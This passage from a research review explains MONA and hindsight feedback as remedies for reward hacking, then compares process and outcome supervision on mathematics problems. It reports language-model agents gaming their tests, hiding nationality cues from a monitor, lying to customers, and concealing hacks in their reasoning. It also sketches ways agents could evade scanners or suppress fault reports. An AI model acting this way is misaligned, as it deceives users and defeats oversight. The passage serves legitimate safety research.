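The main theoretical result, Theorem 3.1, uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show which variables affect which others. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a reward that counts in its training. For an action *a*ᵢ, the state *s*ᵢ that it directly affects, and a task that ends at step *T*, the theorem states that:

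- an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state from *s*ᵢ to *s*_T and every reward from r*ᵢ* to r_T;
- a MONA agent has a control incentive on *s*ᵢ and on the immediate reward and approval for that step, but on no later state or reward.

The proof follows the arrows in the diagram. The action affects *s*ᵢ, which affects the next state, and so on. Each state also affects a reward. Ordinary training counts all of those rewards, so every later state lies on a path from the action to something the agent is trained to maximise. MONA counts only the two rewards for the current step, and no arrows lead from later states to those rewards.

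The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives, such as by making an action seem more useful than it is. The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates, not how the agent behaves. Each step of a hack might happen to look best to the overseer. Or the agent might pick up a goal during training that differs from its reward, and choose an action now that commits it to a later plan. Farquhar and colleagues consider this concern reasonable and trace it largely to Ngo's criticism of myopic training.

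### Easy tests and easy programs

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In the first, the overseer depended on the agent to help measure the agent's own work. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem in plain English, wrote ten tests that a correct program should pass, and then wrote the program. A fixed copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on the share of the agent's own tests that it passed.

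The test score counted for a tenth as much as the program score. Suppose the agent writes ten varied, correct tests, and its program passes seven of them. Ignoring small penalties, it earns 0.1 for the tests and 0.7 for the program, or 0.8 in total. If it writes one very easy test ten times, it still earns 0.1 for the tests, but its program passes all ten, for a total of 1.1. Ordinary training therefore favours the easy tests. MONA scores both sets of tests at 0.1 and doesn't credit the tests with any of the program's score.

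After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were hacking in this way. Asked to sort a list of numbers, one agent wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. Sorting the list would have taken eight more characters, and the reward included a penalty of 0.002 per character, so the wrong program scored 0.016 more than the right one would have. A MONA agent sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more of the measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on high-quality tests not used in training.

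Both methods used the same scores, so the difference came from whether training passed credit back to the first step. MONA agents also tried easy tests during training, but didn't learn to rely on them. They did have a slight incentive to do so, because easy tests are less likely to contain mistakes. A test with a valid input and a wrong answer scored 0.3 instead of 1, so one such mistake in ten tests would lower the test reward from 0.1 to 0.093. That difference of 0.007 is tiny compared with the incentive of 0.3 under ordinary training in the example above.

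The experiment was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve such problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this affected what the agents tried during training.

### Loan decisions that ignore nationality

In the second experiment, an agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, decided on loan applications from its own summaries. Another copy of the model monitored the summaries and penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the applications so that the label (the answer training counted as correct) matched the one predicted by the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the one predicted by nationality 100% of the time.

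A decision that matched the label earned 1 and any other decision earned −1. The best average score without using nationality was therefore

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

while an agent that used nationality could score 1. In five runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored almost perfectly and the MONA agents scored about 0.4. The monitor hardly ever objected to either.

When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, so nationality must have affected their decisions. These agents' summaries contained information about nationality in a form the monitor didn't detect. The MONA agents' scores stayed about the same.

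An agent can learn to hide its reasoning even if nobody penalises it for being open. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality, so agents received more reward when they mentioned it. The ordinary agents still left it out and used it indirectly. The researchers think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before this training, which affected the strategies it tried.

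They also checked that this was a multi-step hack by giving the summaries to a copy of the model that hadn't been trained on the task. Early in training, the copy could use the hidden information almost as well as the agent could, so most of the hack was in the summary. Later, the agent used the information better than the copy did, which suggests that its two steps had adapted to each other.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on a similar loan task. The model reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 70% for the fair rule. They didn't train a MONA version.

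### A camera and two boxes

The third experiment uses a much simpler agent on a four-by-four grid. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera watches the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended solution takes 6 steps, it earns 0.94 points, while a hack that takes 20 steps earns 1.80.

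To simulate a good overseer, the researchers worked out a policy that solved the task as intended. An action's approval was the expected future value of following this policy afterwards, counting a second box in the hole as a loss. They then added random noise to the approval to imitate worse overseers, and varied the horizon, which is the number of steps of reward that training counts (one for MONA).

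With perfect approval and a horizon of one, the agent didn't hack. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even when the noise was large, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. An agent with no approval also needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it hacked less than one with very noisy approval.

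In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A developer would find this pattern hard to use, because nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest hack will take. A longer horizon doesn't always improve the score either. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent earns 91 by looking one step ahead and −91 by looking two steps ahead.

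They also trained neural networks on the camera task and got the same contrast between MONA and ordinary training. When they started with a network that always hacked, training with MONA made it stop, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering a hack.

The simulated overseer had an unusual advantage because its approval came from a policy known to be right. The experiment shows that good approval can replace distant rewards, but not that people could give approval that good in a harder task. MONA still worked with the cruder approval used in the two language-model experiments, which depended on whether tests were correct or whether a summary mentioned nationality.

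### Approval that depends on results

A developer might want to improve the overseer's forecasts by checking them against results. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment. A copy of the model that didn't learn during training read each summary and made a decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent couldn't coordinate with its own later decisions, because they no longer affected the score for the summary.

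Hacking returned anyway. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to favour one nationality, although that model never saw the applicant's nationality. Changing the nationality on the applications changed the decisions.

In the causal diagram for MONA, the approval depends only on the action and the state it directly affects. With the frozen model, arrows lead from the summary to the frozen model's decision, and from that decision to the approval, so the agent can gain by influencing the decision, as it can under ordinary training. The algorithm still trains each step separately, but the approval rewards the agent for what happens later.

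This is why the overseer must rate a plan by whether it seems good, not by what it leads to. The rule conflicts with methods that show evaluators simulated consequences before they rate a plan. Even a forecast can break the rule if the overseer relies on someone else to make it. Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market, where traders bet on how well each loan decision will score. Traders who notice that a summary hints at nationality will expect a high score and bet on one. The overseer sees only the high price and approves the hack. In the extreme case, an overseer could let the agent finish the task, add up the rewards and use the total as approval, which would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

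Shah, one of the paper's authors, would allow a small exception for agents that use a computer. In the comments on the blog post, a reader worried that agents would learn actions that look good to the overseer but achieve nothing. Shah suggests showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This seems safe to him and would prevent many simple mistakes. For example, when an agent is booking a restaurant table, an inattentive overseer might approve of clicking on the menu, but would then see the menu and approve of going back. Shah expects such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

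### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as programs that just return the expected test answers. In the programming experiment, Farquhar and colleagues discouraged these with the penalty for long programs, since a list of special cases takes many characters. At 0.002 points per character, a 500-character program lost as many points as the agent could gain by passing every test. But someone had to know about the hack to choose this penalty, and MONA was designed for hacks that nobody notices. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones.

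MONA agents will also usually earn less measured reward than ordinary agents, because MONA doesn't maximise total reward. This doesn't matter if the missing reward would have come from hacking, but some of it might have come from excellent plans that the overseer couldn't foresee, like AlphaGo's Move 37. Developers need a separate, trustworthy test to distinguish the two, and they may not have one for the tasks where MONA would be most useful.

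Another commenter asked whether MONA agents do any better than an overseer model that chooses the actions itself. Shah replied that the agents' true scores rose during training in both language-model experiments, so they had improved on the model they started from. For the loan task, this is good evidence that the agent did better than the overseer would have, because the overseer was a copy of the original model. The evidence is weaker for the programming task, because the researchers had told the agent, but not the overseer, to program badly.

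Multi-step hacking was sometimes hard to produce. In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this and found ways to signal how much they could pay, but they ended up bidding normally, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame this on problems with the training setup, so the result isn't evidence for or against MONA. The published comparisons therefore come from tasks in which ordinary training was known to go wrong.

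### Approval from a learned overseer

Since then, the only direct test of MONA seems to be a small one by Nathan Heath, an independent researcher. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), Heath returned to the camera task but took the approval from a learned model instead of a policy known to be right. Heath trained one classifier to estimate the probability that an action belongs to intended behaviour and another to estimate the probability that it belongs to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

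| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the original experiment's findings but don't replicate the experiment. The last row comes from one new run of 1,536 training steps, whereas the original runs lasted about a million steps.

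The agent with learned approval did not hack, but it also failed at the task most of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The learned-approval agent's 0% hacking rate is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than the 0% for exact approval. Heath thinks the agent did badly because it had too little training, though the classifiers may also have been too poor to teach it anything. With longer training, it might learn the task, or it might find actions that the classifiers wrongly approve of and start hacking.

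The gap between 99.9% and 11.9% is therefore weak evidence of how much performance MONA loses when its overseer is imperfect. A better test would train some agents with exact approval and others with learned approval, using the same number of steps for both, until their behaviour stopped changing, and would repeat each run many times. It would also need a harder task, since a real overseer has to judge far more than two boxes on a small grid. The main researchers behind MONA said in the comments on their blog post that they had moved on to other work and hoped someone else would test it on more realistic tasks.

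### Whether current systems need MONA

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. Shah said there was little serious reward hacking of any kind, so developers probably wouldn't want to accept MONA's lower performance. The paper advised developers to improve their monitoring first and correct the reward when they found a hack.

Farquhar and colleagues expected this advice to stop working as systems became more capable. They imagined an agent trained to make money that discovers it can do so by sending malicious software. A basic scanner would probably catch the software, even if nobody had anticipated that plan. But if developers used the scanner's warnings as a penalty in ordinary training, the agent might learn to disguise the software. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because disguising the software wouldn't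 seem useful to the overseer.

The claim that there was little serious hacking soon went out of date. In June 2025, the evaluation organisation METR reported that recent frontier models were reward hacking. In the same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to hack rewards in the company's own coding environments. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models also became misaligned in other ways, such as sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. In 2026, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reproduced the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, but the wider misalignment appeared only some of the time. If hacking can have such effects, correcting each hack after it appears is riskier than it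 seemed in early 2025. Preventing the hacking was one of three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study, and MONA might prevent hacks that take several steps.

More recently, Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models to play small grid games in which the reward differs from a hidden score for what the designers want. In one game, the agent should complete laps of a track but can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one square. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to do this, earning about 22 points of reward but hidden scores near 0. Completing laps would have given a hidden score of about 50. Before training, there was no such gap between reward and hidden score. The prompts didn't tell the models the aim of the game, which probably made the problem worse.

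In two other games, Çağatan and Zhao tried a method that assigns credit to individual steps more precisely, but it made no difference. They think the models never tried the right strategy, so there was no success to give credit for. MONA might help here, though nobody has tested this, because an overseer could approve of the first move along the track without waiting for the agent to complete a lap. This benefit would have little to do with short horizons.

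The advice to rely on monitoring has also become less convincing. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) rewarded a language model for bad behaviour on three tasks. One task rewarded it for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user seemed to trust AI. The model learned to do this, but its written reasoning rarely showed why it treated users differently. Across the tasks, models that hacked the reward didn't consistently mention the hack in their reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning missed many cases.

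MONA wouldn't have prevented these hacks, because each took only one response. Biddulph and Carroll tested a different remedy. They left the model unchanged and had another AI system improve the model's written instructions. The resulting instructions usually described the hack openly, and deleting those descriptions reduced the hacking. This remedy works only for what a model can learn from instructions.

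The view that current systems don't need MONA is harder to defend than it was in early 2025, because hacking is now a practical problem and monitors miss some of it. But there is still very little evidence that MONA would solve the problem in large systems without unacceptable drawbacks. It is most worth trying on tasks where an agent's early steps affect how people later judge its work, such as when an agent writes its own tests. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues already thought developers might need MONA if they couldn't tolerate even rare hidden failures and didn't trust their monitor to find them all.

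## Letting evaluators see the consequences first

In MONA, the overseer rates each action without seeing what it leads to. *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), a 2025 Princeton University paper by Liang, Hu and colleagues, proposes the opposite for AI systems that give advice. Evaluators rate the advice only once they have seen a simulation of what happens after someone follows it.

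They worry that an AI system can earn a high rating by making people too optimistic. In one of their examples, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. A chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation said that two of them did, while one trained with simulated hindsight said that none did.

Evaluators giving foresight feedback base their ratings on the consequences they predict, while those giving hindsight feedback rate after seeing real or simulated consequences.

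### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues consider a conversation that ends at step *k*, after which the person acts. The person's utility is the discounted sum of their rewards from step *k* to step *k* + *N*:

U = Σ γᵗ r(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the world and *a*ₜ is what the person does. Let *z* be the person's state of mind when the conversation ends, including their beliefs. Then EU(*s*, *z*) is the utility they can expect if the world is really in state *s*.

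The foresight value averages this over the states the person thinks possible:

V_foresight(*z*) = Σ b(*s*, given *z*) × EU(*s*, *z*)

where b is the probability the person gives to each state. The hindsight value uses the AI's world model, which simulates outcomes:

V_hindsight(*z*) = Σ P(*s*, given *w*) × EU(*s*, *z*)

P is the probability the world model assigns to each state, based on the information *w*. Designers exclude the conversation from *w*, so nothing the AI tells the person can change P.

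The AI's answer affects EU in both formulas, as it should, because advice is useful only if it changes what people do. With foresight feedback, the answer also changes b, so the AI can raise its rating by giving the person false beliefs.

In the television example, buying an item without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. An item with the feature scores the lowest price among such items divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scores 1. Suppose the chatbot's false claim makes the customer 95% sure that the cheaper of the two televisions has 8K. The foresight value of buying it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, but the hindsight value is −1 because it lacks 8K. After an honest answer, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0 on both measures, so the lie scores higher than the honest answer under foresight feedback but lower under hindsight feedback.

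Liang and colleagues also prove that longer simulations bring the evaluator's comparisons closer to the truth. Stopping after *N* steps changes the difference in utility between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight and about 0.05 with 50 steps. The proof covers only the consequences that a simulation misses by stopping early, not mistakes in the simulation itself.

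### Simulated shops, restaurants and courses

The researchers trained chatbots to help people choose products, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot had the details of three options, such as whether a restaurant offered a gluten-free menu, and the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two chatbots had given better service.

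They used two training methods. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO lets the chatbot produce new answers and adjusts it according to a reward model's scores. For shopping advice from Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1, the results were:

| Training | Feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
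| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbots trained on immediate ratings had negative true utility, so customers would have done better to buy nothing, which scores 0. Hindsight feedback made the advice useful on average, though still far from the best possible score of 1. It helped even when the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the outcomes. In the restaurant and course tasks, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction while lowering true utility, and hindsight feedback raised true utility.

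Some dishonesty remained. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight said only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 one, which scores 770 / 950, or about 0.81. The simulation had shown customers only whether the item they bought was suitable, so they never learned about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues also tested a version of hindsight that reveals everything, but real customers rarely get that much information.

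### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

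| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differ by only 0.05, a gap that chance could easily produce with about 100 people in each group. People therefore couldn't tell the harmful adviser from the useful one until they learned the result. Among those who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the immediate rating did not correlate significantly with true utility.

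Hindsight suited this task because the result was a fact about the product and the chatbot had the product's details, so a bad purchase was usually the chatbot's fault. When results depend on luck, hindsight can make ratings worse, as with the students who marked down a surgeon's reasonable decision because the patient died. A simulator could reduce this problem by running the same choice many times and showing the evaluator the range of results.

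None of the feedback used in training came from people. To check the language-model judge, 30 people compared the chatbots in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the judge every time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in 20 attempts. The larger study shows that real people got better advice from a chatbot trained on simulated hindsight, but it didn't test whether people's own hindsight ratings would train one equally well.

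Data from real users suggest that people sometimes rate advice differently after acting on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied feedback from users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Users gave more positive ratings than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. When there were signs that users had acted on such a conversation, ratings were lower than usual for distorted value judgments and actions, but not for distorted beliefs. People who act on a false belief may go on believing it, so hindsight helps only if they find out what really happened.

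*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting people's judgments over time, since a rating given during a conversation can mislead when the consequences come later. Developers can also use what people do afterwards. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a chatbot trained with a model that predicts real users' later behaviour over several periods. In a live test, the chatbot retained more users. Using later behaviour avoids relying on a simulated judge, but people may return for bad reasons. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery, participants were more willing to return to a model that told them they were right.

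### One answer or many steps

Farquhar and colleagues reply to RLHS in the MONA paper. They regard the flattery that RLHS reduces as a single-step reward hack, and worry that hindsight feedback encourages hacks that take several steps. For future systems more capable than people, they think foresight feedback will be safer, with single-step hacks dealt with in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools.

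They rank six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues.
3. The overseer relies on a more powerful predictor.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

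If the overseer finishes the task in a simulator, the agent gains nothing from hacks that the overseer would almost never carry out. But the agent has a reason to nudge the overseer into completing a hack without realising it, as happened with the frozen model in MONA's loan experiment. If the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator, it has much the same incentives as in ordinary training. An imperfect simulator at least gives it no reason to exploit real-world features that the simulator leaves out. Heath proposed testing both kinds of simulation but didn't do so, and nobody seems to have compared all six methods on a realistic task.

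RLHS is closest to the fourth method, with a simulated customer in place of the overseer. The chatbot is supposed to influence the customer, and this does harm only if the simulation or the evaluator scores a bad purchase as a good one. Hindsight is therefore better than MONA when the AI gives a single answer and the result is easy to check. The chatbot then has no later step in which to hide a bad purchase, and MONA wouldn't stop it from lying in a single answer.

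Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the world model, even an inaccurate one, because the model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. They are right, but the chatbot can still exploit existing errors. Suppose the best television is worth 0.8 to a customer, and another is worth −1 because it lacks 8K. If the world model wrongly treats a marketing term as 8K and values the second television at 0.9, training teaches the chatbot to recommend that television. An expert who read the advice and checked the listing, without seeing any simulation, would give better feedback. Such errors matter more when the AI can search more options, as Carey argued about errors in predicted approval.

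An agent that takes many steps can also change what the evaluator sees. Suppose the agent that deletes slow tests starts by turning off fault reporting, then deletes hundreds of useful tests. The simulation shows fast tests and no fault reports, so the engineer rates the result 9. If the agent had made only sensible cuts and left the reports on, the engineer would have seen a few faults and given a 7. Hindsight feedback therefore reinforces both steps of the hack. An engineer who rated the first step in advance would see no good reason to turn off the reports and would rate it low.

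A simulator could prevent this hack by showing the engineer the faults themselves, including those that nobody reported. Simulated hindsight can be safer than real hindsight in this respect, because a simulator can reveal facts that nobody in a real firm would observe. But its designers have to include those facts and think to show them.

Foresight also has drawbacks when many steps interact. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a task in which an agent restocks a business each morning. Training on a daily measure for single items raised the daily scores but lowered profit over 90 days. The measure ignored fees for minimum orders, ageing stock and the cash that all the orders shared. An overseer who rated each order in advance could make the same mistake. Total profit is probably a better guide if the simulator keeps the accounts,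 the agent can't alter them, and the agent can't raise profit in ways the owner would object to, such as cheating suppliers.

### Whether the overseer can use a prediction market

In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues list prediction markets among the ways to produce approval, along with tournaments and whole research projects. They say the main thing to avoid is using the actual outcome of the agent's actions. But about three months after the paper came out, they wrote that an overseer must not predict the future with a highly accurate simulator, such as a prediction market, and then rate the predicted outcome, because this would bring back the incentive for multi-step hacks.

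A later passage in the paper removes most of the conflict. It keeps the market as an option but warns that in the loan task, traders would bet on a summary that hints at nationality, which would lead the overseer to approve the hack.

This problem gets worse as the market becomes more accurate. If the price of an action equals the total score the agent can expect after taking it, the price is a Q-value for the agent's current behaviour. Training the agent to choose the action with the highest price, then updating the prices as its behaviour changes, leads to the same policy as ordinary reinforcement learning.

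A market on a narrower question could be safer. Before approving a loan policy, the overseer might ask traders whether unemployment will rise next year, something the agent can't affect, and use the answer to judge whether the policy makes sense. The two statements are consistent if the market supplies facts and the overseer still has to understand why an action would help, but they conflict if the overseer approves whatever traders expect to score well. The later statement is the safer guide because the paper's short list doesn't distinguish these two uses of a market.

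### Training on the gap between forecast and result

Several papers from 2026 use results to train the agent's own forecasts. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, from Salesforce, ask a model whether its action will succeed before they score it. The model can predict success, predict failure or say that it is unsure. If it makes a definite prediction and turns out to be wrong, that attempt counts for more in training:

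new loss = (1 + α × surprise) × ordinary loss

Surprise is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 otherwise, so with α at 1, a surprising attempt counts twice as much as usual.

Late in ordinary training, 34.2% of the science answers that the model predicted would be right were wrong. With α at 0.5, only 20.9% were wrong, and average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.7%. Giving extra weight to randomly chosen attempts left the error rate at 33.3%, so most of the benefit came from choosing surprising attempts. The method also improved results in conversations with several turns, where the model's usual mistake was to predict failure and then succeed.

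Too much weight on surprise can hurt performance. In one setting with α = 2, the model predicted failure almost every time. Only 2.5% of its predicted successes failed, but its average score was 68.6, compared with 75.8 when α was 1.

This method doesn't protect against reward hacking, because the result still determines which actions training reinforces. Training reinforces a successful hack even more strongly if the model had predicted it would fail.

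Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewards the forecast directly. At every step, the agent states its confidence *c*, from 0 to 1, that it will eventually complete the task. The result *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the forecast earns

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

An agent with a 30% chance of success averages 0.79 if it reports 0.3 but only 0.43 if it reports 0.9, so it does best by reporting its true chance.

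An agent could also improve its forecasts by failing on purpose, since a certain failure is easy to predict. Hathidara's training on live tasks also rewards success, with about the same weight as the forecast. If the chance of success is *p*, an agent that tries and reports *p* honestly earns an average of

*p* + 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*²

An agent that fails deliberately earns 1, so it gains nothing by failing. But if the forecast counted three times as much as success, an agent with a 50% chance of success would earn 2.75 by trying and 3 by failing deliberately. In the experiments, training improved the forecasts without making the agents less successful.

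After the agent trained on live tasks, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was worse at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task. An overseer could use these forecasts to decide which tasks to give to a person, but they would be less useful for noticing that a particular plan had started to go wrong.

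Forecasts of world events are harder for an agent to exploit, because it usually can't influence the events. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains agents to search for information and forecast real events, rewarding them according to what happened. *AlphaBet* (2026) divides the error in such forecasts into an information gap, which comes from missing evidence, and a reporting gap, which comes from misjudging the evidence the agent has. Suppose better evidence would show the chance of an event to be either 1 or 0.2, with equal likelihood, so the agent's current evidence supports a probability of 0.6. If the agent forecasts 0.9, its average squared error compared with the better-informed forecast is (0.1² + 0.7²) / 2 = 0.25. The information gap accounts for 0.16 of this and the reporting gap for 0.09.

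Results are still a noisy way to judge one forecast, since an agent can guess correctly by luck. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) instead rewarded the quality of the agent's reasoning, using five criteria that ignored the result. In two tests, the agent forecast more accurately than agents based on much larger models. It also had a better way to summarise its evidence, which helped even without training, so the reward explains only part of the improvement.

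An overseer could consult a forecaster trained on world events when judging an agent's plan. This would improve the overseer's foresight without using the results of the agent's own actions. However, the agent might still learn which kinds of plans the forecaster overrates.

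## Scoring each step or only the final result

Much of the evidence on scoring steps comes from mathematics problems, which language models solve by writing out their reasoning line by line. Developers score each line in process supervision and only the final answer in outcome supervision. Process supervision is closer to approval of actions, and MONA also scores single steps. But a high step score is a judgment of the step itself only if it means that the line is correct. It can also mean that the line will probably lead to the right answer.

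### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in two main ways. In the outcome version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned from those with the right answer, whatever their reasoning. In the process version, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

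The researchers also trained scorers to choose the best of 96 solutions to each test problem. One kind learned to predict whether the final answer would be right, and another learned from people's judgments of each step. Human raters then looked for mistakes in solutions that had reached the right answer.

| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
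|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Outcome supervision produced nearly as many right answers as process supervision and needed only a few words of human input per problem instead of a few hundred. But it reached more of its right answers through wrong steps. In one solution about a man who changes his face mask, the model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct total of 12.

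The figures for wrong steps are rough because raters often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both raters found it, the figures in the first two rows fall to 7.9% and 4.8%. If one rater is enough, they rise to 31.7% and 18.0%.

Unexpectedly, the outcome scorer's predictions matched people's judgments of the steps more often (85%) than they matched the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. When they trained the outcome model with this scorer instead of a direct check of the answer, wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Outcome data can therefore teach a system to judge steps, at least in a subject where bad steps usually lead to bad answers.

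### A larger test at OpenAI

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger model, GPT-4, and harder problems from the MATH dataset. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first mistake. When a solution is wrong, an outcome label shows only that it contains a mistake, while step labels also show where.

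The step scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but changing one of them to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.08. The scorer picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of test problems when choosing from 1,860 attempts per problem. On recent science and mathematics exams that the model couldn't have seen, with 100 attempts per question, the step scorer reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scorer and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

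The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They had the large step scorer label one set of solutions in two ways, step by step and with a single verdict on whether every step was correct. They made a third set of labels by checking final answers. Step labels worked best regardless of the amount of data, and checking final answers worked worst. The single verdict did better than the answer check because it rejected solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

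Safer training methods sometimes make a system less capable, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics, because it is both safer and more effective. But they tested only how well the scorers chose among finished solutions. They did not use either scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions, so its solutions were not adapted to the scorers' weaknesses.

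The step scorer did miss some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents they started with. After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of which match the one she moved, so the answer is 1/3. The model didn't count the second matching ball and answered 1/6, and the scorer accepted the step.

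The human labels for steps also depended partly on the final result. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers the right final answer, and the labellers marked a step as positive if it made progress towards the solution. Uesato and colleagues asked labellers to find the first step that either contained false information or would have to be undone for the model to reach the right answer.

### Where step scores come from

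Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for substitutes. One is to have another language model judge each step. Another is to use rollouts, in which a model continues the solution from a given step several times and a program checks how many of the continuations reach the right answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used eight rollouts per step. They define a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", and estimate it in two ways:

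- the soft score is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer;
- the hard score is 1 if any of them does, and 0 otherwise.

The soft score estimates the Q-function of the model that writes the continuations. It is assigned to a step but uses only information from final answers, so it is still an outcome score. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly describes such labels as "anchored to the final target".

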